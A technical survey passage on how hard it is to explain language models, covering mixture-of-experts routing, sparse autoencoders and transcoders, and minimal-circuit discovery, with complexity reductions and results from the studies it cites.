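*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) gives the combined output as y = Σ gᵢ(h)Eᵢ(h), where h is the token's vector, Eᵢ is an expert, gᵢ is its routing weight, and the sum includes only the selected experts. The next layer has its own experts and router, which selects again for every token.

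This differs from voting because an expert outputs a vector of thousands of numbers instead of a class, and later layers continue to process the sum. Unselected experts contribute nothing. Experts are also much larger than the trees in a typical forest. In the 31.7-billion-weight model described in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), each of the 23 mixture-of-experts layers has 128 experts, and the router selects six for each token. Each expert has 1,856 hidden units and almost ten million weights. Each layer also has a larger expert that processes every token.

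A small number of active experts does not make explanation tractable in general, since even one expert with a single hidden layer can encode a 3-SAT formula. The router can also encode the formula without help from the experts, even if it selects only one expert and every expert outputs a constant. In this construction, each clause has an expert whose score is 1/2 minus the number of the clause's entries that are true, and one additional expert has a score of 0. A violated clause gives its expert a score of 1/2, while a satisfied clause gives a score of −1/2 or less, so the router selects the additional expert exactly when the input satisfies the formula. If that expert outputs 1 and the others output 0, deciding whether the output ever changes is as hard as 3-SAT. If the router's weights can be very large, three experts are enough to make this problem hard, because comparing their scores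 can encode Subset-Sum.

### How many routes there are

DeepSeek-V3 selects 8 of 256 experts in each of 58 layers. There are about 4 × 10^14 ways to make each selection, so if every combination is allowed, one token has about 10^847 possible routes through the model. The smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30.5 billion weights, of which 3.3 billion are active per token, according to *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026). It selects 8 of 128 experts in each of 48 layers, which gives about 10^583 possible routes. Each token has its own route, so a 1,000-token prompt has 1,000 routes.

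Running the model on a prompt reveals the routes for that prompt, so we don't need to search for them. The number of possible routes matters when we want a guarantee about other inputs, because changing the input units outside a sufficient explanation can change which experts the routers select. We would have to analyse every route that those changes make possible, or else prove that the selections stay the same. Such a proof would let us ignore the inactive experts, but we would still have to analyse billions of active weights.

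In practice, researchers sample alternative routes. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) tested 32 alternatives for each token in four open-weight models, changing the selection only in the last mixture-of-experts layer. It drew the alternatives from the 32 experts with the highest scores. For the two models that use eight experts per token, even this pool allows 10.5 million selections, so the sample covered about three in a million.

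### More experts, and more active ones

Early mixture-of-experts models activated few experts per token. The survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) describes GShard, which had more than 600 billion weights and used two experts per token, and Switch Transformer, which used one. Designers later switched to more, smaller experts. *Tying the Loop* (2026) lists 128 experts per layer for Qwen3, 256 for DeepSeek-V3 and 384 for Kimi K2.

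Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, an open-weight model from July 2026, continues this trend. It uses 16 of 896 experts for each token, according to *Kimi K3开放日*, the company's release notice as reposted by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. The same site's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* reports 2.78 trillion total weights, with about 104.2 billion active per token.

| Model | Total weights | Active weights per token | Experts selected per layer | Share of experts selected |
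|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B (2023) | 47 billion | 13 billion | 2 of 8 | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 8 of 256 | 3.1% |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 8 of 384 | 2.1% |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 2.78 trillion | 104 billion | 16 of 896 | 1.8% |

Mistral Large 4, another open-weight model, has 49 billion of its one trillion weights active, between the counts for the last two models (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*).

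Running times such as m^s depend on the number of members rather than the share that is active. The number of active experts has risen from 2 to 16, even though the share of experts that process a token has fallen from a quarter to less than 2%. The active part of Kimi K3 is more than twice the size of all of Mixtral. Its router can choose among about 7 × 10^33 combinations of experts in each layer, compared with 28 for Mixtral.

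### Whether experts are easier to interpret

Experts could still be useful units for approximate explanations if each one has a recognisable task. Ordinary networks are hard to explain partly because of superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A single neuron may then respond to several unrelated concepts.

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) studied superposition in toy models that compress a list of 100 numbers and then reconstruct it. Each number represents a separate concept, and most are usually zero. The dense model had 20 hidden dimensions. The mixtures divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts, with about a fifth to a quarter of the experts active. Superposition decreased as the number of experts increased, partly because concepts in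 different experts could not interfere with one another. The dense model reconstructed its inputs more accurately than the mixtures, although the gap narrowed with more experts. These models have only one layer and receive concepts that are already separate, so language models may not behave the same way.

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) looked for the same effect in 12 language models. They chose 58 concepts, including parts of speech, programming constructs and types of LaTeX formatting, and collected about 5,000 tokens for each, half of them negative examples. They trained simple classifiers to detect each concept from the activity of 1 to 64 neurons. If one neuron is enough, the network probably represents the concept cleanly.

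In mixture-of-experts models, a single neuron often worked nearly as well as 64. Dense models did much worse with one neuron, and using more neurons closed only part of the gap. OLMoE, which activates one billion weights per token, outperformed a related dense model that activates seven times as many. Models that activated a smaller share of their experts also tended to have cleaner neurons. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates about 6% of its experts, scored higher than Mixtral.

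This comparison probably overstates the advantage of experts. Herbst and colleagues tested every layer of each dense model and every expert of each mixture, and reported the best result for each concept. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts, while a dense model has only a few dozen layers. Among mixtures, those with more experts also had more chances at a high score, which could explain part of the trend with sparsity. Each expert's classifier also used only tokens that the router had sent to that expert, so the router had already done some of the sorting.

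Herbst and colleagues also tried to describe what whole experts do. For every expert in 14 layers across three models, they gave a language model the 20 text passages on which that expert's output was largest and asked for a one-sentence description. The language model then had to use the description to distinguish ten passages where the expert was active from ten where other experts were active. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises misses and false alarms. Some experts had narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, completing chemical names or continuing text about Iranian administrative regions.

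To test whether the descriptions predict an expert's effect on the output, they took ten random experts from each of three OLMoE layers and used each expert's description to write 20 short texts. On its own texts, the expert was usually among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the expected next word, and it often ranked first. The router did not select it in 80% of cases when the text was written for another expert. This is better evidence than the descriptions' scores alone, but it relies on an approximate measure of contribution, and they did not switch experts off to see what changed.

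The routing patterns suggest similar specialisation. Herbst and colleagues grouped the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and compared the mix of clusters that each OLMoE expert received or promoted with the average for its layer. In late layers, the words that experts promoted differed most from the average at the finest grouping. They interpret this as a sign that experts perform narrow tasks rather than cover broad subjects. Part of this difference is automatic, though, because splitting clusters can increase the measured difference but never reduce it.

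A full set of descriptions for DeepSeek-V3, which the study did not include, would cover 14,848 experts. Automated labelling could handle that many, and the descriptions would help an investigator decide where to look. But a description based on the passages where an expert is most active may omit what it does in rarer cases, such as when a prompt contains a hidden trigger. Herbst and colleagues recommend treating the labels as tentative and not relying on interpretability alone for a safety guarantee.

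### Votes among whole models

A system can also run a language model several times on the same question and take the most common answer, or let several AI agents vote. These ensembles are small, often with fewer than ten members, but each member is a full model. Bassan and colleagues point out that an ensemble of neural networks can be merged into one larger network in polynomial time, so voting does not move explanation into a harder complexity class. Explaining an ensemble is still hard in general, because explaining a single network is already hard.

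If we fix the random numbers used to generate each answer, each member's answer depends only on the prompt. Suppose five members give the same yes-or-no answer and we have a sufficient explanation for each of three of them. Keeping all the units in those three explanations fixed guarantees three of the five votes, so together they form a sufficient explanation for the group's answer. A smaller one may exist, because different members can form the majority on different inputs.

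For coarse units such as documents, the number of runs needed for an exact explanation grows only in proportion to the number of ensemble members. Testing every combination of 20 documents takes about one million runs for a single model and about five million for an ensemble of five. This holds only if the members answer independently. If they read one another's messages before voting, we have to rerun the whole discussion for each combination.

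## Number of sparse internal features

An explanation can also refer to units inside a model. Sparse dictionary methods approximate a token's activations, the vector that represents it at some layer, as a sum of a few directions from a large collection. Each direction is an internal feature and ideally stands for one concept, such as "California" or "insecure code".

The dictionary size, *m*, is the total number of features in the collection, which can run into the millions. The active feature count, *a*, is the number of features that are nonzero for one token. According to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), *a* is close to 100 in the standard dictionaries of Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind released for its open-weight Gemma 2 models. An explanation method would therefore be attractive if its running time depended mainly on *a*,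 even if *m* kept growing.

### Superposition

Sparse dictionaries are a response to superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. It adds the hypothesis that networks fit in the extra concepts by using almost perpendicular directions.

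A layer with two dimensions can represent three concepts by using three directions at 120° to one another. To read off a concept, a later layer takes the dot product of the activations with that concept's direction and replaces any negative result with 0. If only one concept is present, with strength 1, its reading is 1 and the other two are −1/2, which become 0. If two are present at that strength, each of their readings drops to 1/2. If all three are present at that strength, the directions cancel and every reading is 0.

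The arrangement therefore works only if few concepts are present at once. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, with room for far more directions that barely interfere, but they too can represent only a limited number of concepts at once. If we could recover the directions, we could describe each vector as a short list of concepts.

### How sparse autoencoders and transcoders work

A sparse autoencoder learns the directions from examples. It has an encoder, which gives each feature a strength, and a decoder, which uses the strengths to rebuild the activations x:

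- fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)
- x̂ = c + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and the sum runs over all m features. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, training adjusts wᵢ, bᵢ, c and dᵢ to minimise the average over many tokens of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖.

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that pushes most strengths to zero. The penalty includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because training could otherwise lower it by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

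A larger λ lowers the active count by an amount that nobody can predict. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) removed the penalty and kept only the *a* largest strengths for each token. Google DeepMind uses a third version, JumpReLU, which gives each feature a threshold and penalises the number of nonzero strengths. In all three versions the active count depends on a setting researchers choose, so it is not simply a property of the model.

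A transcoder has the same two steps, but it reads a feed-forward block's input x and predicts the block's output y. Training minimises ‖y − ŷ(x)‖², again with few active features. A transcoder can therefore replace the block, whereas an autoencoder only describes activations at one point. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. Each such pair of layers needs its own decoder weights, so the number of weights grows with the square of the number of layers.

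### Searching the active features

When only a small number of features are active, researchers can test the effect of each one. *Scaling Monosemanticity* did this with Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized Anthropic model from 2024, using an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The researchers set each active feature to zero at each token in turn and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany". The five features with the largest effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers.

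This test takes one run per active feature per token, so 300 active features for each of 15 tokens would require 4,500 runs. A gradient calculation can estimate all the effects at once, and its estimates had a 0.8 correlation with the measured effects. A feature's strength predicted its effect much less well. The Lakers feature was only the 70th strongest in the prompt, and just three of the ten strongest features were among the ten with the largest effects. The researchers called the example somewhat cherry-picked, since other prompts often yielded features related only to the surface of the input or output.

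Removing features one at a time can miss groups that carry the same information, as with repeated sentences in a prompt. Finding such groups requires searching over sets of features. There are about 7.5 × 10^7 ways to choose five features from 100 active ones, but about 9 × 10^33 ways to choose five from a dictionary of 16 million. At a thousand model runs per second, the first search would take 21 hours and the second more than 10^23 years.

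The smaller number applies to one token at one layer. A 1,000-token prompt with 100 active features per token has 100,000 places where a feature is active, and about 8 × 10^22 ways to choose five of them. Sparsity reduces the number of candidates per token but doesn't stop the total from growing with prompt length.

### Why inactive features matter

A set of features is a sufficient explanation of a model's output only if the output stays the same for every value of the other features, including the inactive ones. Suppose a model refuses to answer a question about poisons, and two of the active features stand for poison and for a request for instructions. Suppose also that it still refuses whichever of the other active features we switch off. The two features might still not be a sufficient explanation, because a feature for fiction, which is inactive on this prompt, might make the model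 answer if it were active.

The dictionary size therefore matters again. If exactly 100 of 16 million features are active at a time and we fix two of them, the other 98 could be any of more than 10^500 sets, even before we consider their strengths. Real text may never produce many of these sets, but to exclude them we would have to analyse all the earlier layers, which is itself a hard problem.

If we only remove features, the inactive ones stay at zero and each active one is either kept or removed, so the earlier results for yes-or-no units apply. With A active features across all the tokens, a full table of removals takes 2^A runs, which is FPT in A but infeasible even for A = 100. Finding a smallest set of features whose removal changes the decision takes about A^k runs, where k is the size of the set (XP in k). Neither method covers features that another prompt might activate.

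For sufficient explanations in the full sense, no known theorem gives tractability in the active feature count alone, and standard reductions show why we should not expect one. Suppose a single token has m on-or-off features, at most a of them active, and each feature represents a node of a graph. Suppose also that the rest of the network answers "yes" exactly when a features are active and every two of them represent connected nodes. With no features active, the network answers "no", and this answer holds for every allowed combination exactly when the graph has no clique of size a. Checking all of the roughly m^a combinations puts the problem in XP, but an FPT algorithm for it would also solve Clique in FPT time.

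With many tokens, the problem is hard even if the number of active features per token is constant. If each token has exactly one active feature from a dictionary of two, "true" and "false", a prompt of n tokens can encode an assignment to the n variables of a 3-SAT formula. Later layers can then check the formula with one hidden unit per clause. Deciding whether the model gives the same answer for every such prompt is therefore coNP-hard, even with a = 1 and m = 2.

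Researchers therefore use the active feature count as a heuristic to shorten the list of features to test, but the list is not guaranteed to contain everything relevant.

### From one layer to whole models

A dictionary is useful for explanation only if it reproduces the activations well. The usual measure is the share of variance unexplained, which is 0% for perfect reconstruction. It is the squared reconstruction error divided by the squared error from always predicting the average activation.

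The first dictionaries for large commercial models appeared in 2024. Templeton and colleagues trained three on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. But 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, which left about 12 million in use.

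Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million features on one late layer of GPT-4 and reduced the share of dead features to 7%. When GPT-4 had to work with the reconstructed activations, its loss, the standard measure of prediction error, rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same dictionary scored 98.2% on a more common measure, which compares this rise in loss with the rise from deleting the activations altogether. Deleting a layer's activations raises loss so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

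Later work covers more layers. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides autoencoders and transcoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million to 27 billion weights. The dictionaries have 16,000 to 1 million features, with targets of 10 to 150 active features. The researchers used the same ranges for every model size, so the ranges are not evidence that a larger model needs only as many active features as a smaller one.

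In the middle layers that McDougall and colleagues evaluated, replacing the main vector that passes from layer to layer with its reconstruction increased the loss more than replacing the outputs of attention or feed-forward blocks, even though the unexplained variance was similar. Reconstruction error is therefore only a rough guide to how much of a model's behaviour a dictionary preserves. The first *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports that transcoders increased the loss more than autoencoders trained on the same blocks' outputs, but suggests that implementation errors might be partly responsible.

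In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feed-forward blocks of an 18-layer research model with cross-layer transcoders. They applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in companion work. According to Knowledge Atlas' summary of the paper, the largest replacement model's most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of prompts.

The newest example, ByteDance's *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), trained a cross-layer transcoder for the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B. It fixed the total at 360 active features per token, and training determined how they were divided among the layers. Most middle layers received 12 to 14, and the last received fewer than one on average. Middle layers were the hardest to reproduce. When every layer instead had ten active features, more than 40% of the variance in layers 15 to 19 remained unexplained.

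| Model and method | Dictionary size | Active features per token | Variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, autoencoders for one layer | 1 to 34 million | under 300 | at most 35% |
| 18-layer model, cross-layer transcoder | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, cross-layer transcoder | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, cross-layer transcoder | 1.2 million | 360 | 27% |

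Zhuo and colleagues measured the share of influence on Qwen3-8B's predicted token that the features could account for, rather than the loss after substitution. On 100 prompts, 62% of the influence could be traced back to the prompt through features alone, and the rest came from reconstruction errors. An alternative transcoder with 452 active features had more unexplained variance (32%) and a lower traced share (59%), so having more active features does not guarantee a better explanation.

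### Holding the error constant

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to their GPT-4 dictionaries that predicts the unexplained share from both counts:

0.61 · a^0.26 · m^(−0.017 − 0.042 ln a) + 0.27 · a^(−0.085)

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, and shrinks faster when more features are active. The second term does not depend on m. The formula gives the following errors for fully trained dictionaries.

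| Dictionary size | 32 active features | 128 active features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 36% | 28% |
| 16 million | 30% | 23% |
| No limit | 20% | 18% |

The last row is an extrapolation. The formula fitted much better with the second term, so a substantial part of the error seems to fall very slowly, if at all, at realistic sizes. Gao and colleagues did not initially expect this term, because an unlimited dictionary could in principle reconstruct everything by giving each possible vector its own direction. Raising the active count does little to reduce the term, since halving it would take about a 3,500-fold increase, far outside the range where the formula applies.

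Zhuo and colleagues varied the dictionary size, m, and the number of active features, a, separately over fourfold ranges. Unexplained variance was roughly proportional to m^(−0.16) and to a^(−0.13). If these trends continued, halving the unexplained variance would take a dictionary about 76 times as large, or about 200 times as many active features.

Larger models' activations are harder to reconstruct from sparse features. Gao and colleagues kept the number of active features at 32 and compared models of increasing size from the GPT-4 family. The larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. The two models in *Circuit Tracing* show a similar pattern. Haiku's transcoder had three times as many features as the 18-layer model's, and 2.7 times as many were active, but it left almost twice as much variance unexplained.

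If the exponents from Qwen3-8B held for Haiku, reducing Haiku's error from 21.7% to 11.5% would require about 1.6 billion features with the same active count, or about 31,000 active features with the same dictionary. These are rough estimates, since exponents from one model may not apply to another. None of these studies measured how the active count must grow with model size when the dictionary stays the same.

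Longer inputs may also require more active features. Gao and colleagues used passages of only 64 tokens and found later tokens harder to reconstruct, perhaps because more features are present by then. Current models accept a million tokens. Researchers can keep the active count at 100 as models and prompts grow, but then the dictionary, the error or both must grow.

### What the error contains

The unexplained part of the activations seems to include information that the model uses. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that replacing activations with a reconstruction can increase a model's loss several times more than a random change of the same size. It also cites a study of the middle layers of Gemma 2, in which one component of the reconstruction error remained almost constant while dictionaries grew tenfold.

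A dictionary can miss rare concepts. Gao and colleagues trained their GPT-4 dictionary on 40 billion tokens. A trigger phrase that occurs once per billion tokens would appear about 40 times, which may be too few for the dictionary to learn a feature for it. If so, the number of active features would still look small on a prompt with the trigger, but the cause of the model's behaviour would be in the dictionary's reconstruction error.

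One reply is to keep the error as an extra term e, so that x = x̂ + e exactly. We can then change individual features while holding e fixed and observe how the original model responds. This makes the test exact for the prompt we test, but e has no label and changes with every input, so we cannot assume it stays fixed when we make claims about other prompts.

Another reply is to train dictionaries for behaviour as well as reconstruction. McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned some of their dictionaries with an added penalty for changing the model's predictions. The penalty encourages a dictionary to keep what affects the model's output, but only on the kinds of text in the dictionary's training data.

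### Curved features

Part of the error may come from the assumption that each concept is a single direction. For example, researchers have found cyclic concepts arranged in circles. Suppose a model represents the time of day as a point on a circle. Four directions a quarter-turn apart can reproduce any point exactly if two features can be active at once. If only one can be active, eight evenly spaced directions leave about 5% of the squared length unexplained on average, and 32 leave about 0.3%.

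The smaller active count would be an artefact here, because the larger dictionary has only cut one continuous quantity into pieces. In the extreme case, Gao and colleagues point out, an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature per token, but its features would have no useful structure. A small active count is therefore evidence of a simple explanation only if the dictionary is also reasonably small and its features are meaningful.

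Zaher and colleagues tested the role of the activations' shape using 844 autoencoders from Gemma Scope, covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models. They estimated each layer's intrinsic dimension (the number of directions in which activations vary locally) and the curvature of its set of activations. Curvature was the best single predictor of how quickly the autoencoders' error fell as their dictionaries grew.

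In real models these properties vary together, so they also trained autoencoders on 150 artificial shapes. Higher intrinsic dimension mainly slowed the improvement from larger dictionaries, while curvature mainly raised the error that remained at the largest size, which was almost zero for flat shapes. It is unclear whether the error on curved shapes would disappear with even larger dictionaries, because the largest ones tested had only 4,096 features.

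### Whether the features belong to the model

As a dictionary grows, one broad feature often splits into several narrow ones. In the 34-million-feature dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge" strongly activated separate features for that bridge, the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases with "Golden Gate", the names of specific bridges, and landmarks. An explanation of the model's next word could cite any of these, and removing one might have little effect because the others remain. So the size of the smallest explanation depends on how finely the dictionary divides concepts.

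*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) trained small networks on a task with a known, limited number of meaningful features, and used dictionaries of up to 16 times the network's width. As the dictionaries grew, the number of features levelled off if the sparsity penalty was strong enough, but kept rising if it was weak. Some splitting is therefore avoidable, but the right penalty is harder to identify for a language model because nobody knows the correct number of features.

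Choosing the active count raises a similar problem. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) cites earlier work showing that an unsuitable value can mix separate concepts in one feature. Some ambiguity would remain with any setting. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that if two concepts always occur together in the data, no method that only minimises reconstruction error can reliably separate them without further assumptions. A safety claim might depend on telling them apart if a new prompt could contain one concept without the other.

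Two training runs can also produce different dictionaries for the same model. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) cites a study that found this for autoencoders trained on the same data. If the features themselves differ, and not just their order, a five-feature explanation in one dictionary may have no counterpart in the other. McDougall and colleagues released some of their dictionaries in versions with different random seeds, so others can check whether an explanation holds across them.

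Readable labels are not enough to show that features explain a model's computation. The title of the 2025 paper on trained and random transformers indicates that automated interpretability scores can be just as high for a network that has learned nothing. Changing a feature and observing the output, as in the Kobe Bryant example, provides better evidence. But even a transcoder that gives the right output may use different steps from the original model, because a cross-layer feature can skip the layers in between.

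Google DeepMind's website describes Matryoshka training as a remedy for several of these flaws. The method requires the first part of a dictionary to work without the rest, which encourages broad features to stay whole. Google DeepMind credits it with more useful concepts and fewer flaws in the new Gemma dictionaries. However, the technical paper lists as an open question whether the method resolves feature splitting.

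### How laboratories use these methods now

Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it had made fundamental research on dictionaries a lower priority, even as it released its largest collection of them. McDougall and colleagues say they are less excited about designing new autoencoders than about using existing ones to debug strange behaviour and analyse circuits. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, explains the change in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* as a shift towards safety problems in current models where researchers can measure success on a concrete task.

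Anthropic continues to develop these methods alongside others. In the June 2026 issue of *Circuits Updates*, Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson call sparse autoencoders a valuable tool and present a version that works with averages over whole turns of a conversation. Averaging could greatly reduce the number of active features in a long prompt, but it can hide a brief trigger. The May issue reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the model help predict whether changing the feature will steer behaviour, which could help researchers choose features to test.

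Anthropic also trains Claude to translate its internal activations into ordinary text, using what it calls natural language autoencoders. Free text has no fixed dictionary size and no count of active features, so these numbers could not limit the work of checking whether a description is accurate.

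## Size of internal circuits

An internal circuit is a subset of a network's components, with the connections among them, that reproduces some behaviour when the rest of the network no longer contributes. A list of active features or neurons leaves out these connections, so it does not explain how the parts work together. The candidate parameter is the number of components in the circuit. If a dozen components were enough to reproduce a model's decision to refuse a request, an investigator could study those instead of billions of weights.

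To test a proposed circuit, researchers have to decide what to do with the model's other components. The simplest option is to set their outputs to zero. Mean ablation fixes each output at its average over ordinary text, and patching replaces it with its value on another input. Researchers also have to decide on which inputs the circuit must match the model. A local circuit matches the model on one input or a known list of inputs, while a global circuit matches it on every possible input.

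### What "minimal" means for a circuit

Adding units to a sufficient set of input units always leaves it sufficient, but adding a component to a working circuit can break it. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate the consequences with a small network that has two yes-or-no inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components:

- v₁ outputs x₂.
- v₂ and v₃ both output x₁.
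- v₄ and v₅ both output x₁ ⊕ x₂, which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1.
- v₆ always outputs 0.

The network combines all six outputs with the same ⊕ operation. The duplicates cancel, so the result is always x₂. The component v₁ is a working circuit by itself. Adding v₂ breaks it because the output becomes x₂ ⊕ x₁. Adding v₃ as well repairs it. A circuit can therefore be minimal in several senses.

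| Type | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one known component breaks the circuit | v₁ to v₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Smallest | No working circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

A search that removes one component at a time can miss a smaller working circuit. For example, the circuit v₁, v₂, v₃ fails if we remove any one component, but v₁ alone still works.

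### How hard the search is

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyses a range of questions about circuits in multilayer perceptrons, treating each neuron as a component. Transformers contain multilayer perceptrons, so the results are also relevant to searches for circuits of neurons in language models.

| Question | For one input | For all inputs |
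|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit of at most u neurons? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can removing at most u neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive the removal of any k neurons from a chosen set H? | coNP-complete, FPT in the size of H | coNP-hard |
| Which sufficient circuit has at least one known breaking point? | Polynomial time | Open |

The first question is W[1]-hard even when the parameter combines the network's depth, its numbers of inputs and outputs, the range of its weights and biases, and the circuit's size, depth and width. Making the network shallow and the circuit small therefore does not put the question in FPT unless FPT = W[1]. The parameter leaves out the network's width because a network with small depth and width has few neurons, and trying every subset of them is an FPT algorithm. That algorithm is impractical for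 a model with millions of neurons.

The proof encodes Clique in a network with four layers. Suppose we want to find a clique of three nodes in a graph with nodes a, b, c and d and connections ab, bc, ac and cd. The network has one input neuron, which sends the value 1 to a separate neuron for each node. Each connection also has a neuron, which outputs 1 only if the neurons for both its endpoints are on. The network's output is yes if at least three connection neurons are on. In the full network all four are on, so the output is yes.

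We then ask for a circuit of at most eight neurons that gives the same answer. The circuit needs the input neuron, the output neuron and three connection neurons, which leaves room for three node neurons. Keeping a, b and c works because all three connections among them exist. Keeping the connections bc, ac and cd would require all four nodes, which is one too many. For a clique of k nodes, the limit is k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2 neurons, and a circuit within that limit exists exactly when the graph has such a clique. The network always has four layers, and its largest bias and all measures of the requested circuit depend only on k. An FPT algorithm parameterized by any of these quantities would therefore give an FPT algorithm for Clique.

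For a single input, checking a proposed circuit takes one run, so trying every set of at most u neurons is an XP algorithm. But one million neurons have about 2 × 10^63 subsets of size 12. The problem is in NP, so a SAT solver could also search for a small local circuit, which Adolfi and colleagues suggest as a practical option.

Global circuits are harder because checking that one matches the network on every input is coNP-hard. This holds even for a circuit that keeps no hidden neurons. Such a circuit always gives the same output, so checking it means deciding whether the network's output is constant. The number of hidden neurons in a global circuit is therefore no better as a parameter than the size of a sufficient explanation.

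Even a nearly smallest circuit is hard to find. Adolfi and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within any chosen percentage of its size. Counting the sufficient circuits is also intractable, so we cannot in general find out how many alternatives a given circuit has.

### What remains tractable

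The third question in the table is tractable if H is small. If a team has identified 20 neurons that seem to support a safeguard, about a million runs are enough to test whether removing any combination of them changes the model's output on a given prompt.

Adolfi and colleagues recommend searching for quasi-minimal circuits. The algorithm lists the n neurons in some order and considers removing the first one, the first two, and so on. Removing none preserves the output and removing all of them destroys it, so at some point in the list, removing one more neuron changes the result. A binary search finds such a point in about log₂ n runs, or about 30 for a billion neurons.

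Suppose there are eight neurons. Removing the first four preserves the output, removing the first six changes it, and removing the first five preserves it. Neurons 6, 7 and 8 then form a sufficient circuit, and neuron 6 is a breaking point. The algorithm cannot determine whether neurons 7 and 8 are both needed. Putting unimportant neurons first, for example by estimating importance with gradients, gives smaller circuits, but the result could still be far larger than the smallest circuit.

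According to Adolfi and colleagues, this helps explain the mixed record of automated circuit discovery. A popular method removes one component at a time and keeps each removal that has little effect. Because it runs in polynomial time, it is unlikely to find minimal circuits reliably, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal ones. It also tests circuits on a limited set of inputs, and a circuit that passes on those inputs can fail on others.

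### Circuits with proofs

Hadad and colleagues replaced such tests with proofs that cover continuous ranges of inputs. One kind of proof guarantees that the circuit's output stays within a set tolerance of the model's for every input in a small neighbourhood of chosen examples. Another guarantees that the circuit stays accurate when the components outside it take any values they could reach on a given range of inputs, not just zero or their average.

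The method checks the first guarantee by joining the model and a copy of the circuit into one network with a shared input. A verification tool, α,β-CROWN, then determines whether the two outputs can differ by more than the tolerance. The method checks the second guarantee by adding a separate input that drives the components outside the circuit.

Requiring both guarantees can also prevent circuits from breaking when components are added. If a circuit works for every allowed value of an outside component, moving that component into the circuit cannot break it, because the component's natural value is one of the allowed values. This argument requires that the outside range include the input range and that every combination of allowed component values also be allowed. Under these conditions, removing components one at a time produces a subset-minimal circuit.

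The experiments used networks that recognise handwritten digits, traffic signs and small photographs, and one that helps guide a taxiing aircraft. The components were neurons in the digit task and convolutional filters, which detect local image patterns, in the other tasks. The table compares circuits that passed tests on sampled images with circuits that satisfied the first guarantee.

| Network | Components | Size from sampling | Share that held over the whole range | Size with proof | Time with proof |
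|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 31 | 12.6 | 19% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 28% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| Photographs | 72 | 16.5 | 47% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| Aircraft | 8 | 5.8 | 10% | 6.8 | 180 s |

Sampling took less than a second, but most of the circuits it found failed somewhere in the neighbourhood. The proved circuits needed only a few more components than the sampled ones, but they still made up a large part of each network, from 27% of the filters in the photograph network to 85% in the aircraft network.

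The circuits' size also depended heavily on the range of inputs over which they had to hold. For the digits, the main experiment allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.01. Raising this limit to 0.05 increased the average circuit size from 15.8 to 28.8 of the 31 neurons, and none of the circuits found by sampling held over the wider range. A circuit may therefore be small because it is only claimed to hold over a narrow range of inputs.

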